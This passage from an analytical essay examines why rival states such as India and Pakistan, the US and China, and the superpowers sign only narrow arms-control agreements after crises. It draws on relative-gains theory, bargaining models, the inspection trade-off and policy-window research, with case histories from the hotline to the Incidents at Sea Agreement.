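| India–Pakistan nuclear sites, 1988 | Delayed | Yes, but each side chooses what to list | No | 1 |
| India–Pakistan notice of exercises, 1991 | Probably delayed | No | Uncertain | 0 or 1 |
| India–Pakistan missile tests, 2005 | Delayed | No | Yes: six months' notice | 1 |
| India–Pakistan nuclear accidents, 2007 | Delayed | Yes, but only after an accident | Yes: six months' notice | 2 |
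| US–China maritime consultation, 1998 | Probably delayed | No | Uncertain | 0 or 1 |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Absent | No | Uncertain | 0 or 1 |
| US–China encounter rules, 2014 | Doubtful | No | No | 0 |

These scores alone would make the claim look very strong. The next table adds the shocks that produced no accord.

| Rivals | An accord followed | No new accord followed |
|---|---|---|
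| India and Pakistan | Osirak and fears of air strikes, 1981–85; Brasstacks, 1986–87; Kashmir, 1990; nuclear tests, 1998 | Kargil, 1999; border standoff, 2001–02; Mumbai attacks, 2008; Pathankot and Uri attacks, 2016; Balakot air strikes, 2019; stray missile, 2022; fighting in 2025 |
| China and the United States | Yellow Sea and Taiwan Strait, 1994–96; Cowpens near miss, 2013 | Belgrade embassy, 1999; Hainan collision, 2001; harassment of the US survey ship Impeccable, 2009; Pelosi visit, 2022; balloon, 2023 |

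By this count, an accord followed 6 of 18 shocks, and the link is doubtful in the case of the Cowpens. Another researcher could draw up a different list, or credit the standoff of 2001–02 with the talks that resumed in 2004. Even so, the accords these rivals did sign were narrow, and most crises led to no accord at all.

Timing helps explain the difference in South Asia. India and Pakistan signed their main accords between 1988 and 2007, when their foreign secretaries met regularly, with some interruptions. Mehmood dates the end of that dialogue to 2008. Later crises, including the four days in 2025 when the two countries bombed each other, came when they had no regular talks in which to negotiate an agreement.

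## Why do rivals stop at measures that give up so little?

Rivals have signed shallow agreements in calm years as well as dangerous ones, so we have to look first at how rivalry itself limits agreements, and then at what a crisis adds. It is puzzling that rivals agree to so little, because arming is so expensive. According to Coe and Vaynman, the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 percent of its output. If two rivals can roughly foresee the military balance an arms race would produce, both would be better off agreeing to that balance at the start and saving the money.

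### The fear of falling behind

A state may turn down an agreement that benefits it because the agreement benefits its rival more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this point against scholars who expected states to cooperate whenever each of them gained something. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal, U, as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its rival's, and k measures how much it worries about falling behind.

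Suppose a limit on missiles is worth 6 to one state and 10 to its rival, and that k, the weight a state gives to the gap between their gains, is 2. The first state's satisfaction is 6 − 2 × 4, or −2, so it refuses the limit even though it would have gained 6. A telephone link worth 1 to each side leaves no gap, so its value stays at 1 whatever k is, and both accept. By this arithmetic, rivals can agree more easily on a small equal gain than on a large unequal one, which fits the record of hotlines and launch notices.

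The formula explains less than it first appears to, because governments can often adjust who gets what. The missile limit is worth 16 in total. With k at 2, a state will accept any share of at least 6.4, so the reluctant state needs only 0.4 more, which could come from a slightly higher ceiling. Fear of relative gains can therefore block a lopsided deal only when the two sides find no trade that would even it out. That happened in 1994, when neither India nor Pakistan would accept the other's terms for a wider ban on attacks.

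Robert Powell argued in 1991 that a state's concern with relative gains depends on its circumstances. A rival's larger gain is dangerous if the rival can use it in a war without losing too much. According to an essay in E-International Relations, prospects for cooperation are bleak when states would lose little by fighting, and much better when they would lose enough to be deterred. The prospect of a ruinous nuclear war should therefore have helped the superpowers cooperate, but it helps less with capabilities that a state can use without starting such a war, such as patrols near a rival's coast.

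Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* found that the search for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two competitors. It also matters much less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, that is, when neither side can profit by cheating while the other complies. The superpowers came close to the two-state case, so missile limits were exposed to the problem, but a hotline was not, because neither side could profit by cheating on it.

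Steven Miller argues in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) that any division of a disputed good leaves at least one side with less than it wanted. In 1993, for example, China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their border, which China had largely imposed in 1962. Goodwill may have followed, but India still accepted less than it wanted. Similarly, freezing weapons at current numbers looks neutral but preserves the lead of whoever is ahead.

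Much of the evidence that states worry about relative gains comes from trade, where Grieco and Michael Mastanduno showed the United States, Europe and Japan all bargaining hard for the larger share. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, replied that hard bargaining is not enough to prove this worry, since negotiators who merely want better terms will also hold out. The relative-gains argument requires a government to fear that its partner will turn the extra gain into military threats or economic extortion, and he found little sign of this fear in the trade talks.

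### Long agreements invite hard bargaining

Fearon divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which agreement to adopt, and then each decides whether to keep it. Most earlier theory dealt with the second stage, where a long future helps because a state that cheats has more to lose. In the first stage, a long future makes agreement harder because states have more reason to hold out for better terms. If a ceiling on missiles will last thirty years, a slightly better ceiling brings thirty years of slight advantage, and the loss from waiting another year to get it is small by comparison.

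In his model two states must choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. On a scale from 0 to 1, let x be what a state gets each year from its preferred deal and y what it gets from its rival's. Let c₁ and c₂ be the yearly losses of the two states while they have no agreement, and let r be the rate at which both discount the future. If neither gives way at once, the average wait is

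t = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

If x = 1, y = 0 and each side loses 5 a year, leaders who discount the future by 10 percent a year will wait one year on average. The average wait is two years at a 5 percent discount rate and ten years at 1 percent. If the two deals are closer in value, at 0.75 and 0.25, leaders with the 10 percent rate settle in under six months on average. Under the formula, there is no wait when the deals are equally good.

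The model's weakest assumption is that only two deals are possible. Governments can usually compromise, and in the simplest models with unlimited offers they agree immediately, however much they care about the future. Fearon accepts this but points out that delay can still occur when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is then a way of showing strength. In the test-ban talks, neither side took the obvious compromise between three inspections a year and eight.

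His evidence is mostly from trade. In the Kennedy Round tariff talks, the main concessions came in May 1967, just before the US president's negotiating authority expired. Two rounds later, governments repeatedly let such deadlines pass while the United States and Europe each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Arms talks seldom have a credible deadline, although Nixon's 1972 visit to Moscow gave the naval negotiators one.

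This theory has an implication for crises that Fearon does not discuss. The alarm after a crisis fades, and permanent limits on weapons take the longest to settle. A hotline leaves almost nothing to argue over, so negotiators can finish it while leaders are still paying attention. Easy exit may also speed up negotiations, since a government has less reason to argue over terms it can soon abandon.

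Fearon also expects vague agreements. If leaders believe nobody could monitor or enforce a real limit, they have no reason to bargain seriously over one. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something loose for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. When they don't negotiate, they leave few documents, so scholars who study only actual negotiations will underestimate how much the fear of cheating matters.

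### Enough inspection, but not too much

The transparency–security trade-off concerns the information that inspections produce. The usual explanation for why states refuse arms control is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman start by asking why a state wouldn't prove its honesty by allowing inspections if a deal would save both sides money.

One answer comes from a model with two states, A and B. In each round, A either offers B a division of what they are disputing or takes a costly step, such as an attack, sanctions or a military build-up. B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment costs money and may fail, but if it succeeds, A will have to make better offers from then on. Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or responds. Under a deal, B stays unarmed in return for better offers from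 A.

An agreement between rivals A and B that needs inspectors has to meet two requirements. A must be likely enough to catch cheating for B to prefer complying. And the monitoring must not reveal so much about B's defences that A would rather break the deal and use what it has learned to attack or to win the arms race. Such an agreement is therefore possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating reveals less than would lead A to break the deal.

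An example with invented numbers and simpler arithmetic than Coe and Vaynman's shows how this works. Suppose rivals A and B have a deal worth 4 to each, and monitoring catches a violation with probability p. If B cheats, it gains 6 if nobody notices and loses the deal if somebody does. B will comply if 6(1 − p) is no more than 4p, so p must be at least 0.6. But suppose that inspectors thorough enough to catch every violation would also learn military secrets worth 10 to A, and that less thorough inspectors would learn proportionally less. A will exploit the secrets once they are worth more than the deal, so B can safely allow a p of no more than 0.4. Since A needs a p of at least 0.6 to keep B from cheating, no level of inspection satisfies both governments.

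| Situation | Least detection A needs | Most inspection B can allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets worth 10 at the sites | 0.60 | 0.40 | No deal |
| Secrets worth only 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Deal with inspectors |
| Satellites alone catch 60 percent of violations | 0.60 | Not needed | Deal without inspectors |
| Weaker limit, so that cheating gains only 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Deal with light inspection |

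The last row bears most directly on why agreements are narrow, because there the rivals get their deal by choosing a limit that matters less. In a similar example from Coe and Vaynman, a state skilled in nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a cap of a hundred weapons than under a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. A hotline needs almost no monitoring.

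The model also implies that if inspection revealed only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of any violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This result depends on the assumption that A makes a single offer that B can take or leave, which rules out the long standoffs in Fearon's model. Rivals might therefore still argue over terms even if inspection posed no danger.

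### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three arms competitions that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had to establish that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections until the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect his life. Inspectors had to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a visit would also show how his guards protected him. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal protection. The United States was meanwhile encouraging coups, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.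 On captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether agreeing to the latest request would endanger the regime. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security.

The evidence on Iraq's motives is strong, but the claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off is weaker because it assumes that a government trying to overthrow Saddam would have been satisfied with his disarmament.

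Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Land and air forces were harder to count because conscripts could quickly become soldiers, and factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have counted them, as they had in Germany after 1918. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have seen how little war material it had. Its navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried about what Japan would learn about the Philippines' defences.

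This is the most persuasive of the three tests because it compares different weapons in the same years and among the same governments. Some ships exceeded the warship limits, including the overweight American carriers and the oversized Japanese cruiser, but the Admiralty had expected small excesses to escape notice and considered them unimportant.

The Cold War test compares failed and successful negotiations in two cases. In the first, a proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, and similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count silos from above. The second is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished medium-range land-based missiles. These moved on trucks and could be hidden from satellites. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials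 eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors could have visited factories working on stealth aircraft. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to a single production site. They also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

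The Soviet Union also had a new leader by the second round, so the better sensor may not be the only reason for the outcome. Still, the two sides kept arguing about inspection until the last stages, after they had settled the other terms, which suggests that inspection was a real obstacle.

### Weapons that resemble ordinary goods

Some technologies make this trade-off harsher than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two properties to classify 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. One is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how much monitoring a limit needs. The other is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors of a widespread technology will see much that is unrelated to the agreement.

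| | Few uses | Used throughout the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted access |
| Military version hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The superpowers' failed talks on anti-satellite weapons are an example. A device that clears debris from orbit could also disable a satellite, and verification would have meant opening up space programmes that also served many other purposes. They apply the same reasoning to emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence.

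Aircraft have probably become easier to recognise as weapons since the interwar years, when the powers could not agree on them. In the 1920s an airliner could become a bomber fairly quickly, but a modern fighter has no civilian equivalent, which probably explains why Vaynman and Volpe place aircraft among the weapons that are easy to recognise. A technology can therefore move from one part of the table to another as engineers develop it.

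This argument runs some risk of circularity because the two researchers already knew whether states had managed to limit each weapon when they judged how recognisable it was. They also had to decide which features mattered most when features conflicted. They do not claim that technology alone settles the outcome.

### What a shock changes, and what it leaves alone

A dangerous event makes leaders take the risks of having no agreement more seriously. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the Cuban missile crisis drove home the threat of nuclear war, and that nothing comparable has happened between today's great powers. He thinks that the longer nuclear weapons go unused, the harder it will be to create that level of concern.

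Each of the three theories can account for this change. In Grieco's formula, a scare might add 3 to what each side gains from the missile limit. The reluctant state's satisfaction becomes 9 − 2 × 4, or 1, and it accepts. In Fearon's model, doubling the yearly cost of having no agreement from 5 to 10 halves the average wait. In the inspection example, a scare that raises the value of the deal from 4 to 6 lowers the detection A needs to 0.5 and raises the inspection B can allow to 0.6, even at the site with the most secrets. A bad enough shock could therefore produce a deep agreement, while a milder one may fall just short. If the value rose only to 5, A would need 0.55 and B could allow only 0.5.

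The same event can also make each side more afraid of the other. If the scare raises k from 2 to 3, the state's satisfaction falls from 1 to −3 and it refuses again. If the scare raises the gain from secret weapons from 6 to 10, the detection needed rises back to about 0.63 and the inspected site stays closed. Weisiger has a similar worry about a serious nuclear crisis over Ukraine, which would alarm everyone but might also convince Moscow that threats work and that American uncertainty about Russian forces is useful.

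A shock does not change what satellites can detect or what inspectors would find at a base, and it usually does not reduce the value of an advantage a state already has. After the Cuban crisis, the American Joint Chiefs still wanted to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and Khrushchev still resisted inspectors. The missile freeze of 1972 and the INF Treaty were easier to verify because of new technology and better-designed inspections, which took years to develop.

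Rivals keep bargaining after a shock. Weisiger points out that a government that seems eager to talk encourages the other to demand more, and he sees the same logic in China's handling of its hotline with Washington. The more Americans stress the line's importance, the more resolve China shows by not answering. He also doubts that false alarms and misread exercises, such as Able Archer in 1983, made governments much more open to arms control.

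### The promise that became a statement

In the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, Washington and Moscow promised to refrain from the threat or use of force. The agreement shows how a real commitment can shrink even when inspection is not the problem.

It began with a much more definite proposal from Brezhnev's government, which suggested in the spring of 1972 that the two countries promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. On 12 May the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, gave Kissinger a draft treaty. Its terms would have bound both sides equally, but they would have weakened NATO, which relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons if it could not otherwise stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. China might also have concluded that Washington was leaving it to face the Soviet Union alone.

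Kissinger neither accepted the draft nor rejected it outright. He kept the British and Chinese governments informed, and British officials secretly helped him rewrite the text. After more than a year of negotiation, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the result on 22 June 1973. The final text made removing the danger of nuclear war an objective. It required the two governments to consult urgently if a nuclear conflict seemed possible, and it did not affect their right of self-defence or their obligations to allies. The agreement scores 0 on the five questions about depth.

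A promise not to use nuclear weapons needs no inspectors, because everyone would notice if a government broke it, so the transparency–security trade-off cannot explain why the promise shrank. The value of the advantage explains it better. Fearon's point about enforcement also applies, since the loss of a treaty would hardly deter a government that had already decided on nuclear war. Nixon made a similar point on the day of the signing, when he told his press secretary that "every war starts by breaking a treaty".

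A partly unclear tape from May 1973 suggests that Nixon saw the agreement as an inducement for Soviet cooperation elsewhere. His administration did not publicize it much, according to Dobrynin's memoirs, because European allies were wary of it and France opposed it. That October, during the Arab–Israeli war, the United States put its forces on alert to warn Moscow against sending troops to the region. Kissinger later wrote that the agreement had "achieved little that was positive".

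No crisis prompted the Soviet proposal, so the 1973 agreement belongs with those of calmer years. NATO's reliance on a particular weapon was enough to leave the agreement's promise empty, even though negotiators had more than a year and no secrets were at stake.

### Senates, generals and haste

Other explanations concern domestic politics. The United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an arms control agreement that no significant group in Congress would oppose. A memorandum about a telephone line doesn't need that vote, which gives presidents a reason to prefer small agreements.

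Ratification explains some American choices but not Soviet or Chinese ones. The Soviet Union had no independent legislature, and China has none, yet the Soviet Union refused inspections for decades. The 1973 agreement took effect on signature, without a Senate vote, and was still among the weakest of all. Coe and Vaynman add that when legislators distrust a treaty, it is often because its inspections are too weak to catch cheating. If so, Senate opposition is partly a result of the trade-off.

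Military objections are a better-supported explanation. The US Navy kept fixed distances and submerged submarines out of the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and the Joint Chiefs resisted a full test ban. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officers who oppose an inspection are protecting a secret or their own budget. During the second round of INF talks, the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals' resistance to inspectors was more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military power, and overruled them. Coe and Vaynman report this episode, which complicates their theory because governments act on how dangerous they believe inspection to be, and that belief may come from officials with reasons to exaggerate.

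Haste is the least convincing of these explanations. Negotiators with only weeks may well leave out whatever is difficult, but longer negotiations have not produced much more demanding agreements. The accidents agreement of 1971 and the Convention on Nuclear Safety each took years to negotiate, and neither provided for inspections.

In her recent book *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman, Coe's co-author, stresses domestic volatility, or political upheaval inside a rival state. Her 2014 thesis of the same name asked why only some agreements between adversaries provide for verification. This kind of explanation emphasizes changes within governments more than shocks between them. It fits the INF Treaty, which followed Gorbachev's rise to power. It also fits the test ban, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in office before the missile crisis and dropped inspections from the ban after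 it.

New leaders have also signed narrow agreements, as Gorbachev did on the risk reduction centres and Benazir Bhutto did on nuclear sites. A change of government can evidently restart stalled talks without leading to a deeper agreement.

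## Does it matter which proposals are ready when a crisis comes?

The fear of falling behind and the dangers of inspection help explain why rivals refuse ambitious agreements, but they don't explain as well why rivals sign one small measure and ignore another. One possible reason is that officials in a crisis have no time to invent anything, so they adopt what somebody has already worked out. If so, agreements after crises may be modest partly because the proposals prepared beforehand were modest, and better preparation could lead to more ambitious agreements.

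### Problems, proposals and politics

This explanation comes from the study of domestic policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces it to a 1972 article by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who doubted that organisations move in an orderly way from problem to solution. In their "garbage can" model, problems, solutions and people with decisions to make come and go independently, and the outcome depends largely on which of them happen to meet.

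The American political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window in a 1984 book on the US federal government. He described three separate streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when the three can come together. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reviewing recent research on the theory, stress how quickly such a window can close.

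Attention can shift overnight, but solutions take much longer to develop. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), specialists keep revising a proposal until it is technically workable and politically acceptable, a process Kingdon called softening. Anyone who wants to use a disaster to promote a measure therefore has to start work on it beforehand. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, advises them to have a proposal ready and the problem well documented.

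The economist Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in his preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, which *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reprints. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought his job was to keep alternatives available until they became politically possible. Friedman was explaining his work as an advocate, and he did not count the crises in which governments ignored good ideas that were available.

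### How often do shocks change policy?

Political scientists call a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His best-known example is the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. In his account, public anger over the spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over legislation. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most such events change which issues dominate a field, and that interest groups then try either to spread the issue or to contain it.

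Changing the agenda is easier than changing policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) studied 85 countries between 2007 and 2015. Each government had scored its own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities that reduce the harm from natural disasters. The study compared changes in these scores with the number of disasters each country had suffered and the resulting deaths and losses, measured against the country's own past. Scores rose in 63 countries, but they rose no more, and if anything slightly less, in countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, had each suffered unusually severe disasters, but Chile's average score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly moved. The study's main weakness is that governments scored themselves.

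Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, identified 13 major Swiss floods between 1848 and 2020 and judged that three of them, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, had led the country to change its whole approach to flood protection. These three did the most economic damage, but they did not stand out in deaths or press coverage. Change also depended on an established group that already favoured it. A flood in 1978 hit 13 cantons and strengthened the case for marking out danger zones, but the 1979 planning law did not include them. The 1987 flood hit only five cantons, yet four years later a new law put land-use planning ahead of engineering works.

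Disasters can also narrow what governments prepare for. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities had reported. Of these measures, 47 percent dealt with the kind of hazard that had already struck the area, and 17 percent with hazards it had not experienced. Where disasters were more frequent, cities took fewer measures against other hazards, even after allowing for city size and political stability. Similarly, after the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers dealt with the slow messages that had just frightened them but left out notice of military manoeuvres.

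The direction of policy change after a crisis depends on who is in power. Poliquin, a researcher at UCLA, and two colleagues examined more than 20,000 gun bills and nearly 3,200 gun laws in American states. Legislatures considered 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, but the clearest effect on laws was in states with Republican legislatures, which passed more laws loosening restrictions. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of stricter laws to have more influence after future shootings because they would have specific policies to promote, though this was not one of the study's findings.

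All of these studies concern single governments. A treaty needs two governments to be open to agreement at the same time, and after a shock one may want an agreement while the other wants to punish it for the crisis. None of the studies systematically recorded whether a finished proposal existed before each shock, so on their own they cannot show how much having one helps.

### Five agreements and their proposals

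The table applies Kingdon's idea to five agreements between rivals. For the risk reduction centres, the shock is the series of alarms in autumn 1983, although the alarms' influence on the agreement is doubtful.

| Agreement | First serious proposal | Shock | Signature or adoption | From proposal to shock | From shock to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1958 | Cuba, October 1962 | June 1963 | About 4 years | 8 months |
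| Partial test ban | April 1959 | Cuba, October 1962 | August 1963 | 3½ years | 9 months |
| Incidents at sea | March or April 1968 | Collisions, 1967 | May 1972 | Proposal came after the shock | About 5 years |
| Chernobyl conventions | 1984 and 1985, as voluntary guidelines | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | 1 to 2 years | 5 months |
| Risk reduction centres | 1983 | Alarms, autumn 1983 | September 1987 | Several months | 4 years |

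The three quickest responses all drew on proposals that were at least a year old. The hotline shows that a proposal can exist for years before political leaders act on it. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, credit the idea to Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, and Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. Both suggested it to American officials in 1958. In 1960 Gorkin raised it with Khrushchev and Kennedy, who expressed interest. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted Kennedy to propose it at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but nobody did.

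A serious crisis over Berlin followed almost at once, in July 1961. It revived the State Department's interest in the link, and Khrushchev said privately that he was still interested. The superpowers signed nothing, although by Kingdon's account this should have been a good moment, because they had a dangerous problem, a simple proposal and two willing leaders. The United States made its formal proposal in April 1962, as part of a plan for general disarmament, and the talks made no progress until after the Cuban missile crisis.

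Both sides then had to separate the link from disarmament. Washington did so in its paper of December 1962. According to Stanley Center (2020), the Soviet Union announced its acceptance on 5 April 1963. EBSCO reports that the Soviet negotiator insisted the link should not depend on a general disarmament treaty, so Moscow had dropped its earlier condition. According to N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. “Hot Line” Interest*, the two chief delegates planned their first private meeting on the link for four days after that announcement. They signed the agreement 76 days after it.

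### When broad and narrow drafts were both ready

Governments had at least ten proposals in front of them when the Cuban crisis began. These included two test-ban drafts, general disarmament itself, and the risk-reduction measures in the American and Soviet plans of 1961 and 1962. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* describes most of those measures.

| Proposal made before October 1962 | Would the rival's people or instruments have entered the country? | Did Washington and Moscow sign it within a year? |
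|---|---|---|
| Link between heads of government | No | Yes |
| Link to the UN Secretary-General | No | No |
| Commission to study the risks of war | No | No |
| Advance notice of large manoeuvres | No | No |
| Ban on joint manoeuvres by allies | No | No |
| Exchange of military missions | Yes | No |
| Observation posts at transport centres and air bases | Yes | No |
| Test ban except underground | No | Yes |
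| Full test ban | Yes | No |
| General and complete disarmament | Yes | No |

The two governments signed two of the ten proposals. All ten were ready, at least on paper, so readiness cannot explain why they chose those two. Both were among the six that did not require access to a rival's territory. Being narrow wasn't enough, though. The link to the Secretary-General would have required almost nothing of either superpower, but evidently neither cared much about it.

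Leaders tried for the broader test ban first. The diplomat Goodby recalls that negotiators had come close to a full ban in 1960, Eisenhower's last year in office. In the spring of 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, reminded Khrushchev that they had both promised renewed efforts the previous October. Their message, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, praised him for accepting on-site verification in principle. They spent the first six months after the crisis on the draft of the full ban, which required inspectors, and settled for the partial ban only when Khrushchev refused to admit any.

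The 1980s offer a similar comparison. In May 1983, after a study ordered by Congress, President Reagan proposed adding a fax link to the hotline. According to FAS, negotiators first met in Moscow that August, weeks before Soviet fighters shot down the Korean airliner. They held three more rounds in 1984 and signed in July, 14 months after the proposal. The senators' plan for risk reduction centres also dates from 1983, but it took four years and lost most of its ambitious functions in that time. It had to wait for a new Soviet leader and a summit, whereas the fax link went ahead during one of the worst periods of the Cold War.

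### Drafts that stayed unsigned

Ambitious proposals failed after crises even when they were well prepared, which suggests that having a draft ready did not shape what governments agreed. The Baruch Plan is the clearest example. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. Inspectors would have had wide access, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working.

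The plan was well prepared, since American officials and scientists had worked out its technical basis in a long report that spring. The Soviet Union replied that governments should ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. It was then developing its own bomb, and the American timetable would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. The Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the Korean War in 1950 made the danger more obvious, but none of them led Moscow to accept the plan. The Soviet test also ended the monopoly on which the plan rested.

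At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange maps of their military installations and allow each other's aircraft to photograph them. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. The terms were equal, but the Soviet Union had more secrets to lose because the United States was a much more open country. American U-2 aircraft began photographing Soviet territory without permission in 1956, and satellites followed in 1960, so the United States came to need the agreement less.

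Open Skies remained unsigned through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed a Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, almost 37 years after Eisenhower's speech. This fits Friedman's account of ideas that people keep available until politics changes. But politics changed because the Cold War ended, and no new confrontation had made Moscow more willing to let foreign aircraft in.

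A narrow draft can also fail repeatedly. By the 1990s American officials had the Soviet–American Incidents at Sea Agreement as a tested model for encounters with the Chinese navy. Beijing did not accept equivalent rules after either the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 or the Hainan collision of 2001, because it wanted an end to the American patrols rather than safer ones.

### Does a missing draft slow things down?

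The best evidence that drafts matter is the speed of the Chernobyl conventions, which government experts based on existing IAEA guidelines.

Even here, the drafts are only part of the explanation. The IAEA had also been publishing voluntary safety codes for power reactors since the 1970s, so a convention on running reactors safely did not have to start from nothing, but it still took eight years. Conventions with similar preparation therefore moved at very different speeds, depending on how much each would require of governments.

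The incidents-at-sea rules are the only case in the table without a proposal before the shock, and they took the longest to agree. But most of the delay came after Washington had made its proposal, because Moscow did not accept talks until November 1970. The two navies then reached an agreement in 18 months. The lack of a draft may have delayed the rules by some months, while Soviet reluctance delayed them by more than two years.

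The India–Pakistan agreement on nuclear sites is also evidence that having a draft ready isn't enough to produce a quick agreement. The two governments signed it two years after their officials had settled nearly all of the text.

### The proposals that history forgets

Four of the five agreements in the first table had a serious proposal before the shock. This is weak support for Kingdon and Friedman, because almost any agreement would pass the same test. Specialists produce proposals all the time, so a historian who starts from a signed text and looks backwards will nearly always find somebody who had suggested it. Looking only at signed agreements is a form of survivorship bias, since it leaves out the proposals that failed.

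The age of a proposal also depends partly on which version is counted as the first. If the hotline began with Schelling and Gorkin, the idea was about four years old when the Cuban missile crisis came. If it began with the formal American proposal of April 1962, it was six months old. A broader definition could move the start back to 1954, when the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack.

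Suppose specialists have 20 proposals in circulation before each crisis, and governments sign two of them. Every signed agreement then has a precursor, but a ready proposal has only a one-in-ten chance of being signed. To learn whether preparation helps, a researcher must compare that chance with the chance of signing a measure nobody had prepared. The second figure is very hard to obtain, because an idea nobody wrote down leaves no record when governments fail to adopt it.

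A researcher could partly answer this question by listing proposals before looking at the results. Official records make this possible. For example, a United Nations report on the Geneva disarmament committee records the American paper of 12 December 1962 among the committee's other business. The researcher would list every proposal in such papers on the eve of each crisis, score its demands, and check after a fixed period which ones the rivals had signed. The researcher would need to do the same for calm years, since Washington and Moscow took ready measures out of larger drafts in 1971 and 1988 without any known crisis.

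Two of the ten proposals of October 1962 succeeded, a much smaller share than the four in five in the first table. But ten proposals from one crisis are too few to establish a rate, and several belonged to the same package, so their failures were not independent.

### Drafts and interests

Some evidence suggests that preparation matters. Soviet and American leaders had both shown interest in a hotline by 1960, so an agreement was compatible with their interests at least three years before the two countries signed one. The timing depended on the crisis and on someone separating the hotline from disarmament. Existing drafts also affect an agreement's form. India and Pakistan's 2007 accord on nuclear accidents reuses the safeguards clause of the 1971 Soviet–American agreement, which suggests that negotiators can adopt a weak clause because it is already written.

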